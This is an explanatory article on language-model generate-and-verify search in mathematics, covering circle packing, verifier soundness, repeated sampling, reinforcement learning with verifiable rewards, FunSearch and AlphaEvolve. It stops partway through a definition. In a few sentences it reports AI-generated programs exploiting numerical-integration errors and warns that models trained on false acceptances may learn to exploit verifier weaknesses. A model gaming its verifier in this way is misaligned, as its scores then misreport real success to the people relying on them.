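# Generate-and-verify search in mathematics with language models: what checkable problems do and do not show about reasoning

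## Proposing answers and checking them: the basic idea

In generate-and-verify search, one part of a system proposes possible answers to a problem, usually a great many, and another part tests each one and keeps those that pass. In recent mathematical work, the part that proposes answers is often a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), an early example from Google DeepMind, pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator that filters out the model's wrong proposals. It produced some of the largest solutions then known for one open problem in combinatorics.

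The generator proposes answers, called candidates. The verifier is a program that accepts, rejects or scores candidates without help from the generator. A candidate may be a proof, a computer program, or a mathematical object such as an arrangement of points.

### Twenty-six circles in a square

A common test for systems that search with language models is to place 26 circles, of any sizes, inside a square with sides of length 1 so that no two overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. David W. Cantrell posted good packings of this kind to an internet forum around 2011.

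Three numbers describe a circle: the coordinates x and y of its centre, and its radius r. A candidate is therefore a list of 78 numbers. To judge it, the verifier first makes sure that every circle stays inside the square, which takes four tests per circle, one for each wall:

r ≤ x, r ≤ 1 − x, r ≤ y, r ≤ 1 − y.

That makes 104 wall tests. Then it takes each pair of circles and compares the distance between their centres with the sum of their radii. Squaring both sides avoids a square root:

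(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)².

Twenty-six circles form 325 pairs, which brings the total to 429 tests. A well-written program also checks that every radius is positive. If the candidate passes, the verifier adds up the radii to get the score. A computer does all this in a tiny fraction of a second.

A reader can build a valid candidate by hand. Five rows of five circles, each of radius 0.1, fit the square exactly. The last circle fits in a gap between four of them, centred at (0.2, 0.2). The squared distance from its centre to that of a nearest neighbour, the circle centred at (0.1, 0.1), is 0.02. A radius of 0.0414 passes the pair test because (0.1 + 0.0414)² is just under 0.02, while 0.0415 fails. The radii sum to 2.5414.

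The best known packing does almost four percent better. Packomania's online table, *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, gives its sum as 2.635983084918. That entry dates from July 2026 and beat the previous record in the sixth decimal place. The packing has no symmetry and 78 points of contact between circles or between circles and walls. Each contact gives an equation, so there are as many equations as unknowns, and someone who knew which circles touch which could in principle solve for the rest. But nobody knows how to tell the right pattern of contacts in advance. Many arrangements are local optima, where any small movement lowers the sum but a very different arrangement would raise it. Larger packings have more local optima, but some of their records can still be beaten cheaply. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes ten new records,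 for between 101 and 114 circles, at a cost of $28.

Answers to this problem are hard to find but easy to check, a property called the generator-verifier gap. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier yields a generator, because one can propose candidates in turn and test each of them. The gap lies in how much computation that search takes. Even if each of the 78 numbers could take only a hundred values, which is far too coarse to set a record, there would be 10¹⁵⁶ candidates to go through.

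Whether such searches can be avoided in general is the P versus NP question, which asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) therefore slightly overstate what is known when they trace the gap between generating and checking to P versus NP in *The Future of Facts* and call generating "provably harder" for many problems. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that generating can also be the easier task, because one correct answer is enough, while a verifier has to handle any answer at all. For example, drawing two networks that plainly differ in structure is easy, but deciding whether one network in an arbitrary pair is a relabelled copy of the other can be much harder.

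### What a language model contributes

Blind search generates candidates without a model's guidance, by enumerating them, choosing them at random or making simple local changes. Local changes are the most useful method. For the circles, a program might start from a random arrangement, nudge one circle, keep the nudge if the sum rises, and repeat until no nudge helps. The result is a local optimum, probably a mediocre one, and the program can then only start again from a different arrangement.

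A language model makes its proposals differently. It writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and what it has written so far, and a random draw picks one. The probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

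Each answer from a language model is a sample from a distribution over text and code, so the same prompt can yield a different candidate every time. Training makes working code and sensible mathematics far more likely than they would be if characters were chosen at random, and it leaves gibberish with almost no probability.

For the circle problem, the model usually writes a program that outputs the 78 numbers, either by placing the circles directly or by searching for good positions. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tried the simplest scheme, in which a model writes many programs independently and the experimenter runs them all and keeps the best result. With a budget of $20, this reached a sum of 2.632, well above that of the hand-made grid.

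More elaborate systems show the model some of the better programs so far and ask it for variations. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied one such system, AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, to 67 problems. They stress that the model's changes to a program "are not random character flips". A random flip nearly always breaks a program, whereas a model can replace one method of arranging circles with another and keep the rest working. But a call to a language model usually takes vastly more computation than a small random change to a candidate. A guided search therefore often examines thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than plain local search, and it does better only if its proposals are better by a similar factor. The two kinds of search can also be combined, since a program written by a model may itself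 spend its running time making millions of small random changes to a packing.

Drawing candidate answers from a learned distribution does not remove a problem's difficulty. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that, for some tasks and generators, producing a string that passes the check is NP-hard even though the check is fast and the generator gives every possible string some chance of appearing. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Success depends on how much probability the generator puts on good answers, and for an open problem nobody knows that beforehand.

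### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, and complete if it never rejects a correct one. Accepting a wrong answer is called a false acceptance.

The hand-made grid shows how easily a simple check loses one of these properties. Neighbouring circles in the grid touch exactly. Two of them have centres at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1), so the squared distance between the centres is 0.04, which is the minimum the pair test allows. But most programming languages store decimals in a binary form that cannot represent 0.1 or 0.3 exactly. They compute 0.3 − 0.1 as 0.19999999999999998, so a strict program rejects a correct packing. The usual fix is to allow a small tolerance. The program then accepts the grid, but it also accepts circles that overlap slightly, so it regains completeness but loses some soundness.

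Exact arithmetic avoids this trade-off. *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) writes the record packing to 50 decimal places, treats each decimal as an exact fraction, and runs all 429 tests in whole-number arithmetic, with no rounding or tolerance.

An incomplete verifier wastes some good candidates by rejecting them, but the search can continue. An unsound verifier can let a false result be recorded as correct, and a generator that makes thousands of attempts has thousands of chances to trigger the flaw, even if only by accident.

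One reason to use a program as the verifier instead of a second language model is that a language model can confirm two conflicting answers. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre trained several open models on invented facts and then retrained them on altered versions. The retrained models gave the new answer when asked to produce one, but when asked to verify, they confirmed both the old answer and the new one.

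### When the candidate is a proof

Even a perfect check of a packing shows only that it exists and has the stated sum, not that it is the best possible. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, note that optimality has been proved only in some trivial cases for this family of problems. An upper bound on all packings requires a proof, and the simplest one uses area. The circles fit in a square of area 1, so π times the sum of their squared radii is at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of 26 radii is then at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. Agarwal lowered this bound to about 2.717 with a much longer proof. The true maximum is between 2.636 and about 2.717.

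No list of 78 numbers could have proved the upper half of that statement. But a proof can also be a candidate if a program can check it. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and their proofs in full detail. A computer then checks every step and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and from what came before. A proof can pass this check and still be hard for people to understand. In September 2026, Scientific American reported on an AI-generated proof that was a step toward solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof had passed in Lean, but one mathematician described the models' English explanation of it as barely readable.

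Computers were finding and checking proofs long before language models. In 1933 E. V. Huntington gave three equations that suffice to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x,

where + plays the part of "or" and n the part of "not". Neither of them could prove it, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on it as well. In the early 1980s S. Winker showed by hand, with insight from computer searches, that it would be enough to derive one modest-looking fact from the Robbins axioms: that there are two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C).

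William McCune's program EQP supplied the missing piece on 10 October 1996. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes the run. EQP started from the Robbins equation and the denial of Winker's condition, and derived further equations by substituting equals for equals, within a limit on size, until it reached a contradiction. This took about eight days on one processor and about 30 megabytes of memory. McCune wrote that "Proofs found by programs are always questionable", so he used EQP's proof to guide a second program, Otter, to a fully detailed version. A third program, simple enough for a person to read through, then checked that version. The generator and the verifier were separate, as they are in today's systems, although EQP, the generator, was not trained on data.

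The New York Times covered the result that December and treated it as a sign that computers were beginning to reason. McCune's laboratory responded with a list of corrections, Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*. In one entry, the laboratory disputed the newspaper's claim that computers had until then proved only easy conjectures, saying that many of the earlier proofs were quite difficult. Kientzle, in the programmers' column *News & Views*, emphasised instead that the proof was short and easy to verify. Within a week of the Times article, Dubuque (1996), in *brute-force vs. intuition*, reposted an old essay of his on chess and mathematics to the internet forum sci.math and remarked that the Robbins proof gave no reason to add to it.

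None of these people doubted the theorem, because it had been checked, but they could still disagree about whether eight days of rewriting equations counted as reasoning. Language models have made this disagreement harder to resolve, because their proposals draw on an enormous record of human mathematics and nobody can follow in detail how a given proposal came about. What can we infer from a checked answer about the process that found it?

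## How a verifier turns rare successes into solutions

A correct answer that passed a check may come from a generator that nearly always solves the problem, or from one that solved it once in thousands of attempts. Readers can't tell which from the answer alone. They also need to know how often a single attempt succeeds, how many attempts were made, and how often the verifier is wrong.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

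Suppose that each sample from a generator is correct with probability p, independently of the others. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, so k samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers call the probability that at least one of the k samples is correct pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the probability p that a sample succeeds is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 samples include at least one success with probability 63%, and 30,000 samples do so with probability 95%, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A sound verifier finds that success among the failures, so with enough samples the system usually solves the problem, even though its generator almost always fails on a single attempt.

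Now let the verifier wrongly accept one wrong candidate in 1,000. The same run of 30,000 samples contains about 3 correct candidates, which pass, and 29,997 wrong ones, of which about 30 also pass. Only 3 of the 33 accepted answers, or 9%, are right. In general, if a verifier accepts every correct candidate and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) f).

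This formula does not depend on the number of samples, so drawing more of them produces more accepted answers, but the share that are right stays just as low. Only a better generator or a stricter verifier raises that share. For 99% of the accepted answers to be right in this example, the verifier could accept no more than about one in a million wrong candidates.

The contribution of selection can be measured in bits. Picking one candidate out of 1/p takes log₂(1/p) bits of information, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. For p = 1 in 10,000, that is about 13 bits. Suppose the answer is one particular sequence of 100 plus and minus signs. Blind guessing leaves all 100 bits to selection and takes about 10³⁰ attempts. A generator that produces the sequence once in 10,000 samples supplies the other 87 bits itself, whether from reasoning, memory of a similar problem or hints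 in the prompt. Each further bit of selection doubles the number of samples needed, so a billion samples provide only about 30 bits, and no realistic number is enough if p is 10⁻³⁰.

The formula assumes a fixed p and independent samples. Both assumptions hold for one model with one prompt and fixed settings, where a mistake that the model keeps repeating makes p smaller. But when p is unknown, a long run of failures is evidence that the next thousand samples will fail. Many systems put earlier attempts into later prompts or change the model between attempts, which makes the samples depend on one another. False acceptances also tend to cluster, because a flaw in the verifier that lets one wrong answer through usually lets through every answer of the same kind.

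Averaging success rates over several problems can also mislead. If one problem has p = 1/2 and another has p = 1 in a million, 100 samples will almost certainly solve only the first. But the average success rate is about 25%, and with that value the formula predicts near-certain success on both.

### Experiments with repeated sampling

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated sampling could improve the results of the models of that time. On most tasks they drew 10,000 independent samples per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For each problem, they divided the number of ways to choose k wrong samples by the number of ways to choose any k samples, which gives the chance that a random batch of k contains no success. They then subtracted that chance from one.

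Small models gained a great deal from repeated attempts at mathematics problems. Pythia-160M has only 160 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On a subset of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers, it solved 0.27% with one attempt and 57% within 10,000. Some of these successes were probably lucky guesses, since the test compared only final answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 successful solutions to easier school problems by a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, but this is weak evidence about Pythia. On programming contest problems, no Pythia model solved anything in 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models had been trained on too little code. Their chance of success on each attempt was too small for a verifier to help.

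The same experiments show how much depends on having a verifier. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 samples per problem, and to 98.4% with 10,000. Both figures depend on an answer key to identify the correct samples. When Brown and colleagues instead picked an answer by majority vote, or with a second model that scored the solutions, the best success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range, because these methods failed to select most of the extra correct answers.

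Coverage of a whole set of problems also grows more slowly than the formula for a single problem suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why. On each problem, the chance of total failure falls exponentially with k, and they confirmed this with the Pythia results on MATH. But the hardest problems dominate what remains unsolved. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems, for instance, the average chance of failure after k samples is

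∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1).

In that case, taking ten times as many samples cuts the unsolved share only about tenfold. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law of this kind if and only if the distribution of p follows a power law near zero.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied verifiers that make mistakes. For two sets of small programming tasks, they used the short test suites supplied with the tasks as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with much longer test suites. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Even with unlimited samples, a model's accuracy can only approach the share of its accepted answers that are right. For several weak models, this limit was below the accuracy that GPT-4o, then a leading model, achieved in a single attempt.

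Stroebl and colleagues assigned a gain of 1 to a correct program and a loss of 4 to a wrong one that passed verification. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for all four models compared, even without counting the computation used. Easy tasks yield a correct program early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The researchers exempt proof checkers, which are sound, from this limit.

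Since then, plain repeated sampling has improved a bound on an open problem. In 1955 Paul Erdős posed the minimum overlap problem, which is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that the most common difference between a number in the first set and a number in the second occurs as few times as possible. Divided by n, the smallest achievable count approaches a constant whose exact value is unknown. A suitable step function, essentially a list of heights, proves an upper bound on this constant. The best human bound was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve had lowered it to 0.380924.

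Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, drew 25,600 independent samples from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the best one gave 0.380906. Each sample was a program that could itself search for up to ten minutes, so the result did not come from the model's proposals alone. On a related problem, the first autocorrelation inequality, the best of the same number of samples gave 1.51004, slightly worse than the human record of 1.50973.

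### Putting the verifier into training

Selecting verified outputs does not change the model, but reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on the verifier's verdicts, which raises p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

For each training problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. The verifier gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, usually by comparing the final result with a known solution or by running tests. A common method called GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each answer, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. The training step makes the right answer's tokens more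 likely and the wrong answers' tokens less likely. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats over many problems.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and that problem contributes nothing to training. With p = 1 in 10,000, this happens to more than 99.9% of groups. So this kind of training needs occasional successes, as selection does. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a formal result that no algorithm in a broad family of such methods can make progress if the model never produces a correct answer. False acceptances do more damage in training than in a search because, as Stroebl and colleagues warn, a model trained on them may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

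### Does training add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes a model better at finding answers it could already find. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models, which had not had this training, caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds.

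One of their runs trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With enough samples, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, instead raised the pass@k curve at every k.

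Guessing is a serious concern in such comparisons. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem, and that many random guesses would include the correct answer with probability 64%. To guard against this, they removed problems whose answers the base model could occasionally guess without working, then read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. Those numbers are small, but the curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

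Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this means. If a problem yields even one success in eight samples, a reasonable estimate of p is 1/8, which makes pass@256 equal to 1 to fourteen decimal places. Further training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256 and only makes the model's answers more alike, which lowers its chances of solving other problems. Most of standard training goes to problems of this kind, so a falling average may hide real gains.

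In their own experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two hard test sets only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The table above shows a similar pattern, with most of the gain in pass@1 on test problems coming in the first 150 steps and most of the loss in pass@256 later. This suggests that Yue and colleagues were partly measuring the effect of training for too long.

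Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although more problems were lost than gained. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. Their setup penalises wrong answers, so a group of eight failures still changes the model. This is the best evidence here that RLVR can enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before. But 256 failures do not show that p was zero. If p is 1 in 1,000, all 256 attempts fail 77% of the time, so training may have raised the probability of a solution the base model could already produce.

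*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.6. The model then solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 samples will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model succeeds about once in eight attempts. It can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

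Three other papers, all from 2026, examine what RLVR changes in a model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and finds that training can destroy coverage the base model already had, with problems it solves only occasionally most at risk. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* studied a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems, where training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Replacing a few of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices preserved more variety and gave a higher pass@256 than the trained model itself. Making the base model favour its own most likely answers did not reliably reproduce the gain, so the training did more than concentrate probability on those answers. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* is closer to Yue's view, reporting that RLVR changed the models' outputs but not their internal representations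 of arithmetic errors.

The claim that a solution was "already in the base model" means little without a stated number of attempts, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. The standard training in these experiments greatly improves results when the model gets one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts the trained model usually solves fewer problems than the base model. Most of the experiments used open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and they don't show what much longer training of much larger models can add.

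### Training on a single open problem

An open problem has no known answer to train a model on, but attempts at it can sometimes be scored, and the model can be trained on those scores. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) does this on one problem while the model is trying to solve it. At each step, the system picks 32 earlier programs, asks the model for 16 revisions of each, and runs and scores all 512 results. It stores new programs for later steps and uses the scores as training rewards. *CURIO* (2026) likewise trains on scored programs, and its seven test problems include the 26 circles.

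A search is much more likely to succeed if it can work in steps. Suppose a record-setting program is ten improvements away from the starting point, and the model finds each improvement once in 100 attempts. The chance of making all ten in a row is 10⁻²⁰. But if the verifier scores every intermediate program, the search can keep each improvement and look for the next, which takes about 1,000 attempts altogether. Selection then supplies 6.6 bits at each of the ten steps, or 66 bits in total. This works only if the score rises along the way, so a check that returns only yes or no at the end can't guide the search.

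Wang and colleagues ran the same search with and without training, which isolates the effect of training better than most comparisons. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average sum of radii for the 26 circles over three runs was 2.35 after 200 steps with training and 2.10 after 600 steps without. Even the best trained run, at 2.52, fell short of the hand-made grid's 2.5414. An 8-billion-parameter model came close to the record either way. Its best runs with and without training differed by about two millionths, less than the search could gain from the small overlaps that the verifier tolerated. Wang and colleagues then shrank the circles to remove the overlaps and got a valid packing with a sum of 2.63598308, which matches Packomania's record to eight decimal places.

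Two further tests suggest that the small model learned something about improving programs. On another problem, the third autocorrelation inequality, training helped when it rewarded better scores but not when it rewarded only answers in the right format. After training on the circles, the model also did better on other problems without further training. With only three runs per setting, the size of these effects is uncertain.

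Yuksekgonul and colleagues used their 25,600 independent samples as a baseline for a similar method, TTT-Discover. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent candidate. TTT-Discover therefore weights each candidate in proportion to e^(βR), where R is its score and β sets how strongly the weighting favours the best candidates. With β = 50, a score of 1.1 gets about 148 times the weight of a score of 1.0.

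TTT-Discover lowered the minimum overlap bound to 0.380876 at a cost of about $500, while independent sampling with the same model and number of samples reached 0.380906. It also set a record of 1.50287 on the first autocorrelation inequality. But TTT-Discover both trained on earlier solutions and reused them, while each independent sample started from scratch, so its advantage can't be attributed to training alone. A third run, which reused earlier attempts without training, reached only 0.380965 on minimum overlap, but the length limit cut off many of its answers.

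## Searching over programs: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover add training to a search method that also works without it. FunSearch applied this method to open mathematical problems in 2023, and AlphaEvolve extended it in 2025.

### One turn of the loop

Take the 26 circles again. The user supplies a description of the problem, a first program and an evaluator. The first program is typically naive, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains, so one that prints the hand-made grid would do. Each turn of the loop then has four steps:

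1. The system picks a few programs from its collection, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt and asks the language model for a better version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program within a time limit and scores the result. A program that crashes or outputs overlapping circles fails.
4. The system adds the new program to the collection if it scores well, and the next turn begins.

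If the system always picked the top scorer, the collection would soon fill with near copies of one program, and the search would get stuck. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to keep the collection varied. The island model divides the programs into groups that evolve separately and only occasionally exchange members. MAP-Elites sorts programs into bins by some feature, such as length, and keeps the best one in each bin, so a short program with a middling score can survive alongside a long one with a high score. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) describes AlphaEvolve as a combination of language models and MAP-Elites. Simpler versions can also set records. The $28 search in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* kept only its best program and called the model once per turn.

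### Why search over programs

Georgiev and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the problem of building a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of four links. The best answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 links. Any of the 1,225 pairs of points could be linked or not, so a search over networks has 2¹²²⁵ possibilities, or about 10³⁶⁹.

But a few lines of code can build the best network. The code arranges the points as five pentagons and five pentagrams. It numbers the pentagons from 0 to 4, the pentagrams from 0 to 4, and the corners of each shape from 0 to 4. It links each corner of a pentagon to the next corner, and each corner of a pentagram to the corner two places on. Then it links corner j of pentagon h to one corner of each pentagram i, whose number is the remainder when h × i + j is divided by 5.

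An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and it is low for very few objects. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, so such programs can describe fewer than one in 2²²⁵ of the networks on 50 points. A language model that writes short, conventional code therefore proposes regular objects far more often than random sampling would. Many different programs may also build the same good network, while a messy local optimum may have no short program.

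This helps only if the best object is regular or close to it. The record packing of 26 circles is not close to regular, and a program that finds an object like that usually has to run a search itself.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, that contains no three points in a line. Lines wrap around the grid's edges, so three points form a line exactly when their values in each coordinate are all equal or all different. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four points, for example (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). When FunSearch appeared, mathematicians knew the maximum size only up to dimension 6, where it is 112.

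In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points and about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ subsets, but checking any one of them is easy. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so for a set of 512 points, a program goes through the 130,816 pairs and looks up whether the third point is also in the set.

The FunSearch team wrote most of the search program by hand. It goes through the grid in order of priority and adds each point that does not complete a line with two points already chosen. The language model, Google's PaLM 2, wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. Every function that ran therefore produced a valid cap set, and its score was the size of that set. The best function produced a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8, where the previous record was 496.

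For large n, the maximum size grows roughly like cⁿ for some constant c. FunSearch also raised the lower bound on c from 2.2180 to 2.2202. *A curated collection of optimization constants* (Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao, 2026) still listed 2.2202 as the lower bound in June 2026, with an upper bound of 2.756.

Short programs were also useful because people could read them. Fawzi and Romera Paredes write that the team noticed symmetries in the code of some high-scoring programs, built those symmetries into the problem and then got better results. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked with the team, called the solutions "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers".

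### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop with stronger models and much longer programs. Georgiev and colleagues compare the two systems' typical use:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands are enough |
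| Choice of model | small models; larger ones gave no benefit | gains from the strongest models |
| Time to evaluate a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, feedback and other context |

The drop from millions of samples in FunSearch to thousands in AlphaEvolve reflects more than better models, since each AlphaEvolve program can also do far more computing.

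Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in two modes. In search mode, each evolved program is a heuristic for searching through candidate objects. The evaluator gives it a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can thus lead to millions of quick trials. If 5,000 heuristics each try a million objects, the run examines five billion objects with only 5,000 model calls.

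Each new heuristic starts from the best object found so far and tries to improve it. Early in a run this favours programs that explore widely, and later it favours those that make fine adjustments. The final object may therefore come from a chain of different heuristics, none of which could have found it alone. This makes the search hard to interpret, although anyone can still study the object.

The researchers arrived at search mode after an earlier approach failed. Their first problem was to find how large the smallest overlap between a function and its shifted copies can be, over all shifts from 0 to 1. They had the model propose one function per call, and the evaluator scored that function and thousands of simple transformations of it. The results were poor, and some proposals exploited errors in the numerical integration. *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant*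 (2026) has since improved the bound on this problem with an explicit construction.

In generalizer mode, the program must work for every size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. The hope is that the model finds a pattern in good solutions for small n and writes a rule that also works for large n.

The Kakeya needle problem shows how much harder it is to find a general construction than to find good ones for particular cases. In one version, n thin triangles lean at different angles, and the task is to slide them sideways until they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat a classical construction by Keich for particular values of n within one or two hours, but most of its arrangements were irregular and had no obvious pattern to extend to other values. In generalizer mode, its programs did worse than Keich's construction for large n until the researchers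 suggested that construction as a starting point.

A heuristic can also work at sizes it wasn't evolved for, even without a general formula. Kravatskiy and colleagues used a model to evolve separate routines for creating, improving and disturbing an arrangement of hexagons inside a larger hexagon. They evolved the program only for 11 hexagons, where it set a record, but with more computing time the same program also set records for 12, 15 and 16.

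### The 67-problem study

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner chose 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some of them already solved. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others. On average, setting up a problem took at most a few hours. Because AlphaEvolve builds examples, for most problems it could improve only the upper bound or only the lower bound.

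AlphaEvolve raised the record for the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Another improvement was to difference bases, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The aim is to minimize the square of the set's size divided by n. AlphaEvolve lowered the best value from 2.6571 to 2.6390, but only after the researchers had shown it code for a known construction.

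Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were "already within reach of current mathematics" but that nobody had yet found, because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes time. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They based this judgement on using the 2025 version of AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems, and did not test it formally. A search can also fail because the score was badly chosen or the run was too short.

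Many of the study's records did not last long. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to such problems, read each other's and discuss them. By May 2026 the agents had set new records on 11 of its 15 problems. Some gains were tiny, such as a packing of 21 circles in a rectangle that improved only in the seventh decimal place.

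The known lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions rose much further, from 593 to 604. Agents first found an arrangement of 594 spheres that very nearly fitted. One agent reduced the remaining overlap to less than 10⁻⁵⁰, then noticed that most of the inner products between the spheres' position vectors were almost exactly simple whole numbers. Rounding them gave an arrangement that fits exactly. Its regular structure helped agents build the larger arrangements.

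Later systems sometimes start from published records. *EvoDuet* (Jeong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) added web search to the loop and reported beating the best earlier programs on eight of 21 tasks. The eleven runs that beat or matched a record cost an average of about $46 each. One of the eight improvements was on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where the bound fell from 0.380868 to 0.380859. But the model had found a published construction online that already gave 0.380859, and its own changes only affected later decimals.

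### The first autocorrelation inequality

Let f be a function that is never negative, is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, and has an area of 1 under its graph. Its autoconvolution is

(f ∗ f)(t) = ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx.

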